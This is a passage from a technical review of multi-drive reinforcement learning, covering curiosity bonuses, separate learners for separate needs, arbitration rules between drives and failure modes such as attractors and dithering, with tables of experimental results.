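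Combining the two rewards is a sensible hedge for a designer who doesn't know whether an environment will be predictable. The results are also modest evidence for having several drives, since the best drive depended on the environment, as it did in the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues. However, the worlds were tiny, and adding or multiplying two rewards still produces a single number.

### Exploring without a bonus

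The result from Craftax, a large survival and dungeon game, supports the opposite conclusion. Nishimori and colleagues started from the idea that exploration is worthwhile only if the agent will get another try, so they score a policy by the best of several attempts rather than by its average.

Suppose one of two levers pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and there is a 75% chance that the right-hand lever is the one that pays. An agent with one try should always pull the right-hand lever, which pays 0.75 on average. If the best of two tries counts, pulling the same lever twice still gives 0.75, but choosing the right-hand lever 75% of the time on each try gives about 0.81. The agent explores only to collect more task reward. Once it is sure which lever pays, it should pull that one every time.

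In Craftax, they applied this idea to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO plus two kinds of bonus, RND and an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions, whether or not they lead anywhere new. Every agent trained for a billion steps, in five separate runs.

| Method | Share of maximum reward (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 9.31% ± 1.00 |
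| PPO with RND | 9.62% ± 1.54 |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | 11.66% ± 0.33 |
| PPO with both | 11.68% ± 0.30 |
| Retry method without a bonus | 11.87% ± 0.16 |

The curiosity bonus made almost no difference, whether or not the agent also had an entropy bonus. Without either bonus, the retry method matched the best of the other methods, but it needed tuning, because a slightly higher retry setting reduced its score to 10.79%. Nishimori and colleagues say their agent's behaviour looked more like random variation in its actions than a planned search, though they suspect that more structured exploration may also have helped.

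RND, one of the most popular curiosity rewards, did not help in Craftax, a game much more open than Atari games. But all of the agents compared earned less than an eighth of the available reward, so better exploration could still matter a great deal there. On ten Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the same team found that less exploration was better. PPO scored higher without its entropy bonus, and the retry method did best at settings that barely encouraged exploration.

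### When curiosity competes with upkeep

Exploration is riskier for a field robot, which may be lost if it runs out of power, than for an Atari agent, which starts again when it dies. In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf studied this risk in two grid worlds where an agent had to maintain its energy and physical health. Better resources were further from the start, among squares that damaged the agent. When they simply added a curiosity reward to the agent's other rewards, it explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to neglect its energy and health.

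They compared this with a non-linear rule that scores the agent's expected totals $V_k$ by

$$V = -\sum_k e^{-(V_k - c_k)}$$

where $c_k$ is a constant that gives objective $k$ priority. They set it to 5 for upkeep and 0 for curiosity. If both totals stand at 3, a small improvement in upkeep is worth about 148 times as much as the same improvement in curiosity. If upkeep reaches 8 while curiosity stays at 3, the two are worth the same. Agents with this rule explored reliably and kept themselves going.

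The result is a reason for caution about adding curiosity to other needs, but the type of curiosity probably contributed to it. Al-Husaini and Rolf base their bonus on $1 - n_s/t$, where $n_s$ is the number of visits to a square and $t$ is the number of steps so far. An agent that divides its time evenly among 50 squares still gets 98% of the maximum bonus from each, however long it runs. A count bonus would have dropped to about 2% of its maximum after the experiment's 100,000 steps. They did not test a linear sum with a bonus that fades, which might have let the agent look after itself once it knew the map.

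### Should curiosity fade?

A temporary bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, eventually leaving only the task, whereas a lasting drive competes with the task for the agent's whole life. The count bonus is temporary. Its total over $N$ visits to one place is roughly $2\beta\sqrt N$, so 10,000 visits yield about $200\beta$, an average of $0.02\beta$ per visit. Any steady task reward will outweigh it in the long run.

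Most of the evidence favours temporary curiosity rewards. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds with a single distant goal. When agents observed a simple description of the grid, those with the count bonus learned fastest in every world, and their behaviour settled down as the bonus faded. A lasting reward for varied actions kept agents exploring easy worlds when they should have headed for the goal. DIAYN, the method that best matched the fruit flies, did worst. It rewards skills that are easy to tell apart, which the agent could learn without going far.

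The count bonus lost its advantage when the agent saw images instead. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of deciding which images show the same situation. The bonus fades as the agent revisits a situation, so it is only useful if the agent can recognise where it has been. In two of the worlds, the reward for varied actions did slightly better.

Agent57 often became less curious as it trained. On *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, the highest-scoring policies were curious and short-sighted early in training, and less curious and more far-sighted later. On *Hero*, however, a highly curious policy remained the best throughout. Part of the novelty reward also resets in every game, so Agent57 never loses all incentive to explore. The entropy bonus that helped PPO in Craftax also had a constant weight. The forgetful bird from the earlier experiments needed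 a reward for neglected actions all its life, because it couldn't remember where it had looked.

For a fixed task and an agent with a good memory, the evidence supports a temporary bonus. But open environments change. If a storm uncovers new rocks at a site the robot has visited 10,000 times, a count bonus there is still only 1% of its original size, so the robot has almost no reason to look again. Curiosity should fade when there is little left to learn and return when there is more. The learned reward of Zheng and colleagues came close to this. It pushed agents to explore again shortly before two objects swapped values, but it had trained over many lifetimes in a world where the swaps came at regular intervals.

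## Do separate learners for separate needs beat one combined learner?

Agent57 became more robust when separate networks learned its task reward and its curiosity reward, although its objective stayed the same. Designers can also give needs such as food and water their own learners. Dulberg and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea in their grid world, comparing a single network that served all four needs with four smaller networks that served one need each. The four-network agent added the networks' Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest total.

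### Four needs in a grid world

Each of the four resources has its own rich patch, ten squares from the next. The agent starts in the middle of the grid with all four levels at 0.5, below the set-point of 5, and each level falls by 0.004 per step. The agent has only one life, so it must learn while its levels fall.

The four-network agent needed much less deliberate exploration. Both agents began by acting at random and ended up doing so only 1% of the time, with a transition that ranged from 1 step to 10,000 across experiments. The single network did better with a longer transition. The four-network agent did well at every setting, and with a one-step transition it matched or beat the best single-network agents.

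Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that each learner, by pursuing its own need, makes the others explore. When the food learner has the strongest preference, the agent walks to the food, and the water learner gets experience of squares it would not have chosen.

The four-network agent also learned faster. In runs with 5,000 steps of exploration, it held all its levels steady sooner than the single-network agent, which overshot the set-points before settling.

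In another test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through training, at step 15,000. Neither agent had seen such a value before, and nothing they did could change it. The four-network agent kept the other three levels near their set-points, while the single-network agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The same team extended the work to a wider range of simulated environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Separate learners again explored without a special bonus. They also coped better with changing worlds and kept balancing their needs well as the number of needs grew, which the team attributes to better exploration and more efficient representation. A network that serves one need may have fewer features of the world to learn about than one that serves every need, which has to learn how a larger set of combined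 circumstances affects its reward.

### The rewards differ as well as the learners

In the 2022 experiment, the single learner's combined reward pays very little for meeting a small need while a larger one is unmet, whereas each separate learner's reward ignores the other needs. This difference becomes extreme when a level is stuck far from its set-point:

| Largest other deviation | Separate learner's reward for relieving a one-unit deficit | Single learner's reward for the same action |
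|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 units | 1 | 0.06 |
| 15 units, as in the test with the fixed level | 1 | 0.002 |

The last figure comes from the formula for the total drive. With one level stuck at 20 and another one unit short, the drive is $\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} \approx 225.002$. Fully meeting the second need lowers it only to 225. The single learner therefore had almost no incentive left to look after the three needs it could still meet, which might explain its failure without reference to the number of networks.

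A simple control would be to give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards. That is the same as using the total drive

$$D = \sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2$$

in which a stuck level has no effect on the reward for the others. Larger deficits would still earn larger rewards, but an urgent need would no longer suppress the rest, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of animal motivation. That suppression is useful when an animal can do something about the urgent need. A field robot with a broken thermometer that always reads "far too hot" would be better off without it.

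The reward formula may not explain everything. All four separate networks also received the unfamiliar value of 20 as an input, and it did not disrupt them. But three were still getting normal rewards, so they had a chance to relearn.

The 2023 paper's abstract describes its single-network agents as using "a single aggregate measure of success" and mentions no control in which the separate rewards add up to the combined one. Its results on changing worlds could therefore have the same weakness, especially if a change leaves one need far from its set-point.

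The two agents also learn from different information. At every step, the four-network agent gets four rewards, each labelled with its need, while the single learner gets one number. If a move raises the food level while the water level falls, the single learner's reward reflects only the net effect. It observes all four levels, but its training doesn't require it to work out which change produced the reward.

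The needs conflict less than they might appear to. A lap of the four patches takes 40 steps and lowers each level by 0.16. If the patches follow the standard formula for a bell curve, one step at the centre of a patch restores about that much. An agent that has learned where the patches are can easily meet all four needs, so the experiment mostly measures how fast each design learns and is much weaker evidence of how it would handle scarce resources.

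### Splitting one score among many learners

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) avoids the mismatch in rewards by splitting a single reward, the game score, into parts that add up to it exactly. A separate set of network outputs, called a head, learns action values for each part, and the agent chooses its action from the sum of those values.

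The first test used a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each game put fruit at five of them, and the agent got 1 point for each fruit it ate. The standard and hybrid agents had identical networks. The only difference was that the standard agent learned from the total score, while each of the hybrid agent's ten heads learned from the fruit at one location.

The hybrid agent performed clearly better, most likely because it had extra information about which fruit produced each point. Better exploration cannot explain the gap, since both agents learned from random moves, and neither can a difference in the total reward.

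This information makes the problem much smaller. The agent can be on any of 100 squares, and there are 638 possible sets of remaining fruit, so the total score depends on up to 63,800 combinations. The score from a single fruit depends only on the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so ten tables of 100 positions would be enough.

The hybrid agent did best when each head predicted the reward it would get if the agent moved at random from then on. These predictions add up to the correct total for a randomly moving agent. If each prediction instead assumes that the agent will pursue only one fruit, the sum can mislead the agent. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried both types of prediction for the standard agent and used whichever worked better.

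The hybrid agent improved further when the researchers used knowledge of the game to restrict each head's inputs to the agent's position and one fruit, and to indicate when no more reward was possible. The standard agent did worse with the restricted-input network. Separate learners therefore make it easier for designers to use what they know about each part of the reward.

The second test was *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In the table, "fixed start" means the game always begins the same way, and "random start" means it begins at various points taken from human play. A3C is a standard learning algorithm.

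| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, given the location of each object | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid agent | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The hybrid agent trained on about 150 million frames, compared with 800 million for A3C, but it had a lot of help from the researchers. Their software picked out every pellet, fruit and ghost on the screen, and they set the value of each type of object by hand, with a large penalty for touching a ghost. The agent then learned almost 1,800 small value functions, each predicting how easily the player could reach one location. This reduced around $10^{77}$ possible screens to about 1,000 situations per learner.

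A3C scored about the same with the objects' locations as without them, so that information was not enough by itself. A3C still lacked the hybrid agent's built-in assumption that an object's value depends only on its position and the player's. The scores therefore show how well separate learners can work when designers know how to divide up the problem, and are weaker evidence about worlds where nobody knows this in advance.

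The hybrid agent also needed deliberate exploration. Without it, the agent tended to repeat the same bad route and performed very poorly. In the grid world, separate learners needed almost no deliberate exploration. Needs there keep running down, so different learners take the lead at different times, while a pellet's value stays the same until the player eats it. Separate learners may explore on their own only when something keeps changing which of them has the strongest preference.

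Van Seijen and colleagues also reached the highest possible score, 999,990 points, by storing sequences of moves that had completed a level without losing a life. This method works because the game always starts the same way, so the score is not evidence for separate learners.

All the hybrid agent's learners served one objective, the game score. An engineer building a robot only to collect samples could use the same method, with a learner for each sampling site. The benefit comes from dividing up the learning, so an agent can get it with only one final goal.

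### What one combined learner can do

A single learner can also manage a body with more than one need, if it gets enough practice. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to keep two nutrients near their set-points. The animal had to control eight joints and make a new decision every twentieth of a second. Its reward was based on how much the sum of squared deviations from the set-points fell, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. The grid-world comparison did not include this additive type of reward.

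Each ball of food supplied enough of its nutrient for about 33 seconds, and an agent died if either nutrient level drifted too far. The agents learned to walk, find food and choose the type they were short of. Training took up to 150 million steps, 5,000 times as many as in the grid world. Yoshida and colleagues did not compare the agents with separate learners, which might have needed less experience.

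The researchers then studied how the agents compromised when the only food available had the wrong balance of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, but every food contains twice as much red as blue. It could follow one of three rules:

| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the combined target | 12 | 6 |
| Make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 13.3 | 6.7 |
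| Meet the blue target and ignore red | 20 | 10 |

Biologists have seen all three patterns in locusts. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them with the same reward and learning algorithm by changing only how the simulated body processed nutrients. They also moved agents from the first pattern towards the third by weighting blue up to 16 times as heavily as red. At 16 times the weight, the closest point in the example would be 18 units of red and 9 of blue. So a single reward can produce different compromises between needs, and designers can adjust them.

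The agents adapted less well when the food changed. During training, blue balls had contained only the blue nutrient. In some tests every ball contained mostly red, yet agents that were short of blue kept collecting blue balls even though they already had too much red. They couldn't correct the mistake because learning was switched off for these tests. The averages included only agents that survived.

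*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a more serious failure. The agent's main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A single network learned from the task reward plus a combined reward for three needs, which the agent met by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The needs did not improve exploration once Metoyer controlled for the hints they gave about the key and the door.

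Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs at once. Agents with this action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Abandoning the task to keep using the reset could not have earned more, because the needs could give a total reward of at most 0.75 per game, and some route to the goal earned more than that in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. The best routes used the reset once or twice and then finished the task. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents solved the task in every run.

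The combined reward was higher for finishing the task than for giving up, but the learner did not discover this. Separate learners might have done better, because resetting the needs would not have changed the task learner's rewards. But the task learner would still have had to reach the goal often enough to learn anything, and Metoyer did not test separate learners.

### Does the number of objectives matter?

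The 2023 extension of the grid-world study reports that separate learners still perform well as the number of needs grows. Few other experiments address this, since most benchmarks for agents with several objectives have only two to four. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) trained a traffic-light controller with sixteen objectives, one for the waiting time in each incoming lane.

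Park and Sung's controller had to learn a good policy for any weighting of the lanes, which gets much harder as lanes are added. If weights come in steps of a tenth and add up to one, there are 286 ways to weight four lanes and about 3.3 million ways to weight sixteen. They therefore compressed the sixteen lanes' rewards into four weighted averages, and learned the averaging weights during training.

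All the averaging weights had to be positive, so a policy that improves one lane without making any other worse scores higher on all four averages. Any policy that is best for some weighting of the averages must therefore be on the original Pareto front. When Park and Sung removed the requirement for positive weights, the method failed completely.

The measure of success was hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the learned policies match or beat, measured from a fixed poor result. Compression increased it 38-fold over the same algorithm with all sixteen rewards. Volume grows quickly in sixteen dimensions, so stretching each dimension by only about 26% would have the same effect. In a moon-landing game with five objectives, compression increased the hypervolume about eightfold.

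Merging related objectives can therefore help when an agent has many of them. But both versions used one network, so the result doesn't show how sixteen separate learners would have performed. And a robot whose priorities never change doesn't need a policy for every weighting of its objectives.

A single network may handle many objectives if they are simple. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that one agent's performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives in a resource-allocation task quadrupled, given a large enough network and enough training. Each objective depended on its own product, and more of that product was always better. The main measure was the share of available resources the agent used, so an agent could score well and still divide them badly.

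*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also argues that weighted sums hide conflicts between objectives, but notes that learning a separate value function for each objective takes a lot of experience and computation. In the grid world, the four networks together were no larger than the single one, and they learned faster. That may not hold for a robot that needs a large network to interpret its camera images. If the learners share most of that network, as the hybrid agent's heads did in the fruit experiment, each added need could take little extra computation.

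### Replications and larger tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the grid-world comparison, or to have compared separate learners for separate needs with one combined learner in a rich open world. In 2022, Dulberg and colleagues said they aimed to move to rich three-dimensional environments, and predicted that the advantages would be larger there.

Other researchers cite the work as support for separate drives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists it among the empirical reasons to keep objectives separate. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the results more cautiously, as suggesting that separate learners are more efficient in complex environments.

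In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular agents handled unfamiliar conditions better than agents with one undivided network, even after the undivided agents had trained for much longer. The modules divided up the computation for a single navigation task rather than representing different needs. Some of the robustness in the grid world might therefore also come from dividing the network, regardless of the rewards.

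*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) tested robots that have to avoid colliding with one another. When the researchers replaced a reward that reflected the whole swarm's interests with a selfish one, the modular learner performed as well as before, but the comparison learner did much worse. The researchers could not explain this. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) divided a simulated industrial plant between an agent that sorts material and another that presses it into bales. The two agents control different machines, so unlike the drives of one robot, they never have to agree on a single action.

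Crafter would be a good setting for a larger test because its player's needs compete for time. The test would still need to include a single learner whose reward is the sum of the separate learners' rewards, or it would have the same confound as the grid-world test.

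## How are conflicts between drives settled, and what goes wrong?

Most of the agents with separate learners chose actions by adding up the learners' values for each action. Other arbitration procedures can produce different actions from the same preferences. On the field robot's hot afternoon, the sampling learner gave its highest value to collecting the sample (6), the charging learner to driving to the charger (5), and the cooling learner to parking in the shade (4).

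| Procedure | How it picks an action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Highest total value | Drives to the charger |
| Simple vote | One vote per learner | Three-way tie |
| Weighted vote | Votes count more from learners with stronger preferences | Drives to the charger |
| Highest bid | The learner with the highest single value takes command | Collects the sample |
| Scheduling | A timetable or rule gives each drive its turn | Depends on the timetable |
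| Learned arbitrator | Another learner finds out which drives to follow in each situation | Depends on its training |

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) describes a weighted vote that measures the strength of a learner's preference by the standard deviation of its values. The standard deviations are about 2.6 for sampling, 3.1 for charging and 2.9 for cooling, so the charging learner wins. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) reviews several rules, including the highest-bid rule. Here that rule picks the action with the lowest total because it doesn't count what another sample would do to the battery and the motors.

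*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) suggests treating arbitration as scheduling. For example, engineers might guarantee the charging drive an hour at the base every day. This would make the trade-off between needs explicit without requiring engineers to compare one drive's values with another's. But a fixed hour could come too late if the battery drained early.

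### Why adding values can leave an agent stuck

In Q-learning, a standard method, a learner values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. When several learners share a body, each calculates its values as if it will choose every later action, although the arbitrator may overrule it. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequences. In any situation $s$,

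$$\sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

The left side is the sum of what each learner would get if it could choose the action itself. The right side is the highest total the learners can get from a single action. The two are equal only if one action is best for every learner, so the left side overestimates the value of situations where the learners disagree.

Suppose an agent can go to food, go to water or wait. Food and water are worth 1 each, reaching either one ends the run, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going to the food scores 1 from the food learner and 0 from the water learner, for a total of 1. Each learner's estimate for waiting assumes the agent will go to that learner's goal on the next step, so waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and it never eats or drinks.

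This resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between equally good food and water, except that the agent can get stuck even when one goal is worth more than the other. This happens whenever $\gamma$ is greater than the larger goal's share of the total. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent would keep waiting even if food were worth eight times as much as water, so a growing hunger would free it only once hunger far outweighed thirst. Acting at random now and then wouldn't correct its values.

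Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. They give another example in which the agent stands against a wall to its south, with one fruit two moves to the north, one two moves to the east and one two moves to the west. Each fruit is worth 1. A step towards one fruit scores $\gamma$ for that fruit and $\gamma^3$ for each of the others, which are now three moves away. If the agent pushes into the wall, it stays two moves from all three, and each scores $\gamma^2$. Pushing into the wall wins if

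$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (2\gamma - 1)(1-\gamma) > 0$$

This holds for every $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, pushing into the wall scores 2.43 and moving towards a fruit scores 2.36. Both are too high, since collecting all three fruits one after another would be worth about 1.88. An agent that can't stand still may similarly keep moving among such situations without ever reaching a goal.

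Attractors can't arise if no action sets any goal back by more than a wasted turn. Laroche and colleagues suggest that this can hold when an agent divides resources among tasks, but a robot that drives towards one place usually gets further from another. They also prove that a deterministic world has no attractors if every move can be undone, there are no penalties, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With four directions, the limit is 1/3. A reward that arrives on the tenth move then counts for about a twenty-thousandth of its value, so the agent avoids getting stuck by being extremely short-sighted.

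### Correcting the learners' expectations

One remedy is for each learner to calculate its values as if all later actions were random. Laroche and colleagues call this agnostic planning, and the hybrid agent that played *Ms. Pac-Man* used it. In the food and water example, waiting then scores about 0.86, so the agent goes to one of its goals.

The drawback is too much caution near danger. On a narrow bridge where two of the four possible moves lead over the edge, an agent moving at random would survive five steps only once in 32 attempts on average. Learners whose value estimates assume random moves will therefore give the bridge a very low value, even if the agent could cross it safely every time.

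In another remedy, empathic planning, each learner predicts what the arbitrator will actually do. Waiting one step before going to a goal is then worth 0.9 in total, so the agent goes at once. Russell and Zimdars had already shown that adding values gives the best overall policy if the learners use Sarsa, which evaluates the actions the agent really takes, but not if they use Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues prove that empathic planning also finds the best policy, provided every learner observes the full situation.

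However, separate learners usually observe only part of the situation. A learner that tracks only one fruit can't predict how the arbitrator will respond to the others, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Laroche and colleagues tested these methods in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts that move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. Each fruit location had its own learner.

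| Later actions that each learner expects | $\gamma$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own favourites | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Its own favourites | 0.9 | Stood still in the middle until a ghost came close |
| Random ones | 0.9 | Fairly good, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| The arbitrator's choices | 0.9 | Near-optimal, but struggled with the last fruits |

The short-sighted agent did well partly because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. It was much less reliable when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a fruit ten moves away has a value of only 0.0003, which is easily lost in noise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is 0.39. Empathic planning did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance. It also settled on a policy in every experiment, though this was not guaranteed.

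### Rewards on different scales

Multiplying all of a learner's rewards by ten doesn't change how it behaves on its own, but it gives the learner ten times the influence when its values are added to those of other learners. Simpkins illustrates this with a rabbit that has a wolf directly to its right and food just beyond the wolf. The table corrects a small arithmetic error in the original.

| Move | Food learner | Wolf learner | Sum | Sum with food rewards ×10 |
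|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the wolf | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

The rabbit moves away from the wolf with the original rewards but walks into it with the larger food rewards, even though neither learner's preferences have changed. The weighted vote has the same weakness, because multiplying a learner's values by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten.

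Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a five-by-five grid. They scored the rabbit 1 for each step when it ate, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, an agent that added up the learners' values settled at a lower score.

Arbi-Q settles conflicts between drives with an arbitrator that learns which drive to obey in each situation. The arbitrator does not use the size of the drives' value estimates, so rescaling the rewards did not reduce Arbi-Q's score. Arbi-Q also did equally well whether the drives learned by Sarsa or Q-learning.

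This arbitrator needs a reward of its own, and Simpkins and Isbell gave it the same score they used to judge the agents. The agent that added up values never learned from that score. This difference makes the test a poor guide to which method performs better overall, although Arbi-Q's robustness to scale follows from its design. Arbi-Q also learned far more slowly. If the arbitrator must observe the full situation, it has to learn a value for each drive in all 15,625 possible situations. With two drives, that is half as many values as a single learner needs for four actions, so much of the simplification is lost.

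### No perfect voting rule

An arbitrator could avoid the scale problem by using only the order in which each drive ranks the actions. Bhat and colleagues show that this has a cost too, by applying a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. With three or more actions, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of drives.
- If every drive prefers one action, the agent takes it.
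- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on a third.
- Rescaling a drive's values makes no difference.
- No drive always gets its way.

Suppose, for example, that driving heats the field robot's motors more than collecting samples does, so the cooling learner values parking in the shade at 4, collecting at −1 and driving at −3. The other learners' values stay the same. Two of the three learners now prefer collecting to driving, two prefer driving to parking, and two prefer parking to collecting. Whatever the robot does, a majority of the learners would prefer a different action.

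Adding the values doesn't break the tie either, because each action totals 3. An engineer could double the sampling learner's values so that collecting wins, but the result would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding values therefore gives up the condition about rescaling. Bhat and colleagues propose giving up the ban on dictators instead and letting a "benevolent dictator" decide for the drives. Arbi-Q is one way to build it.

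Like Pitis's theorem about drives with different time horizons, this result shows that no method works perfectly for every set of drives, though a particular set may still have a good one. A team that builds all three of a robot's drives can agree on their scales and test the combinations that matter. The result is a bigger problem for engineers who want to combine drives that different people wrote separately.

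### One winner or a compromise?

Arbi-Q follows one drive at a time, so it can miss actions that are acceptable to all of them. Gupta and colleagues note that in a version of the rabbit game, the wolf follows the rabbit almost everywhere. The rabbit ignores the wolf when the food drive controls it, and doesn't collect food when the wolf drive does. The best move is often the safe one that also leads towards food.

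The arbitrator GRACIAS gives each drive a weight between 0 and 1 in each situation, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the drives' values. It learns the weights from an overall reward, and it must learn more slowly than the drives so that their values are nearly settled when it weights them. GRACIAS handled badly scaled rewards and learned faster than Arbi-Q. In the Atari game *Qbert*, an agent using fixed weights never learned a good policy, even with comparable reward scales, probably because the importance of each drive changes during the game.

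Wolf and Musolesi (2023) made a similar comparison in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, with components that included written rules, stored experience and learned skills. An arbitrator that blended the components' preferences learned more efficiently than the comparison methods in all four environments. An arbitrator that gave control to one component at a time learned less steadily.

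Older evidence for compromise comes from simulated animals. In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) built a world where an animal had to find food, water and mates, control its temperature, avoid predators and return to its den at night. The animals did not learn, and Tyrrell wrote and tuned their rules by hand. He ran each action-selection mechanism 6,600 times across four versions of the world. Fitness depended on mating, so the animals also had to survive long enough to mate.

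| Mechanism | How it chooses | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | Combines the preferences of all needs, then picks an action | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need picks the action | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | Picks one need, then narrows down the options within it | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's model | Needs build up like water in a tank and drain when the animal acts on them | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Activation spreads between linked actions | 0.25 |

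In one of Tyrrell's examples, the most direct escape from a hazard is to the south, but moving west also takes the animal away from the hazard and towards food. The free-flow hierarchy can select west, whereas a rigid hierarchy first ranks the hazard as most important and so sends the animal south.

Combining preferences wasn't enough. Tyrrell's first free-flow version, which added them up, had a fitness of zero in every run. The successful version used a better combining rule and gave less weight to distant or uncertain rewards. Tyrrell developed those improvements, so it may have benefited from closer attention than the other systems, although Tyrrell tried to spend about the same time tuning each one. Bryson later reported in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* that a different hierarchical system outperformed fully parallel ones in the same simulated world.

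### How animals avoid dithering

An agent that always serves its most urgent need may keep switching between needs before it satisfies any of them. If the field robot needs to charge slightly more than it needs to cool down, it sets off for the charger. Moving heats its motors, so it turns back towards the shade before it gets there, and cools down until charging is more urgent again.

Tyrrell's first version of the drives mechanism had this problem. The strength of thirst was 0.95 times the shortage of water, whether or not there was any water nearby. Tyrrell changed it to

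$$0.95 \times (\text{shortage} + \text{shortage} \times \text{cue})$$

where the cue, from 0 to 1, is the strength of the animal's perception or memory of water. Suppose the animal's water shortage is 0.4 and its food shortage is 0.5. It is standing at a pool, with no food in sight or memory. Under the old rule, hunger wins by 0.475 to 0.38 and the animal walks away from the water. If both needs follow the new rule, thirst has a strength of 0.76, and the animal drinks until its water shortage falls to 0.25. The change stopped the dithering and let the animal take advantage of food and water that it came across.

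Real animals also tend to continue what they have started. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023), mice that were both hungry and thirsty made hundreds of choices between food and water from two equally accessible spouts. They chose the same reward many times in a row, then switched suddenly, neither alternating regularly nor satisfying one need completely before turning to the other. When the two needs were about equal, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the levels of hunger and thirst did.

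The mice's needs still influenced their choices, but only by changing the odds. When the researchers activated thirst neurons in hungry mice, the mice sometimes switched from food to water, and they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation stopped. Richman and colleagues model this as a brain state that drifts randomly across a landscape of valleys, whose shape depends on the animal's needs. The valleys keep the animal on one goal, and the random drift eventually moves it to another. Random switching would be less useful to the agent that waits between food and water, because its values would draw it back to waiting.

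*Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* reports that fruit flies alternate between these activities and adjust their priorities to the context. Even genetically identical flies in the same conditions made different choices.

Engineers can build in persistence by giving the current action a bonus. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) does this in a small robot with drives resembling hunger and fear. The robot's arbitrator imitates the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions that help select actions, and simulated dopamine controls how easily an action can be selected. The robot moved slowly or couldn't start when dopamine was too low. When it was too high, actions that had lost the competition interfered with the robot's movements, and it sometimes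 switched more often. At either extreme, the robot could become trapped in unproductive behaviour, so one badly set parameter can make an agent fail even if its drives are good.

### When an arbitrator is worth the trouble

A designer who uses separate drives doesn't have to write one reward that covers every need, but must design an arbitrator. If the arbitrator adds up the drives' values, the designer must set their scales, which is the same problem as choosing the weights in a single reward. If the arbitrator learns from an overall reward, the designer must write that reward, and a single learner could then train on it directly. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, such a learner was slower but eventually did about as well as GRACIAS.

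The trade makes sense when engineers can reuse drives. A company with a well-tested charging drive could install it in many different robots and train only the arbitrator for each. Gupta and colleagues found that GRACIAS learned faster when one of its drives was already trained, while the single learner could not use that drive. Separate drives also suit problems where each need depends on only a small part of the situation.

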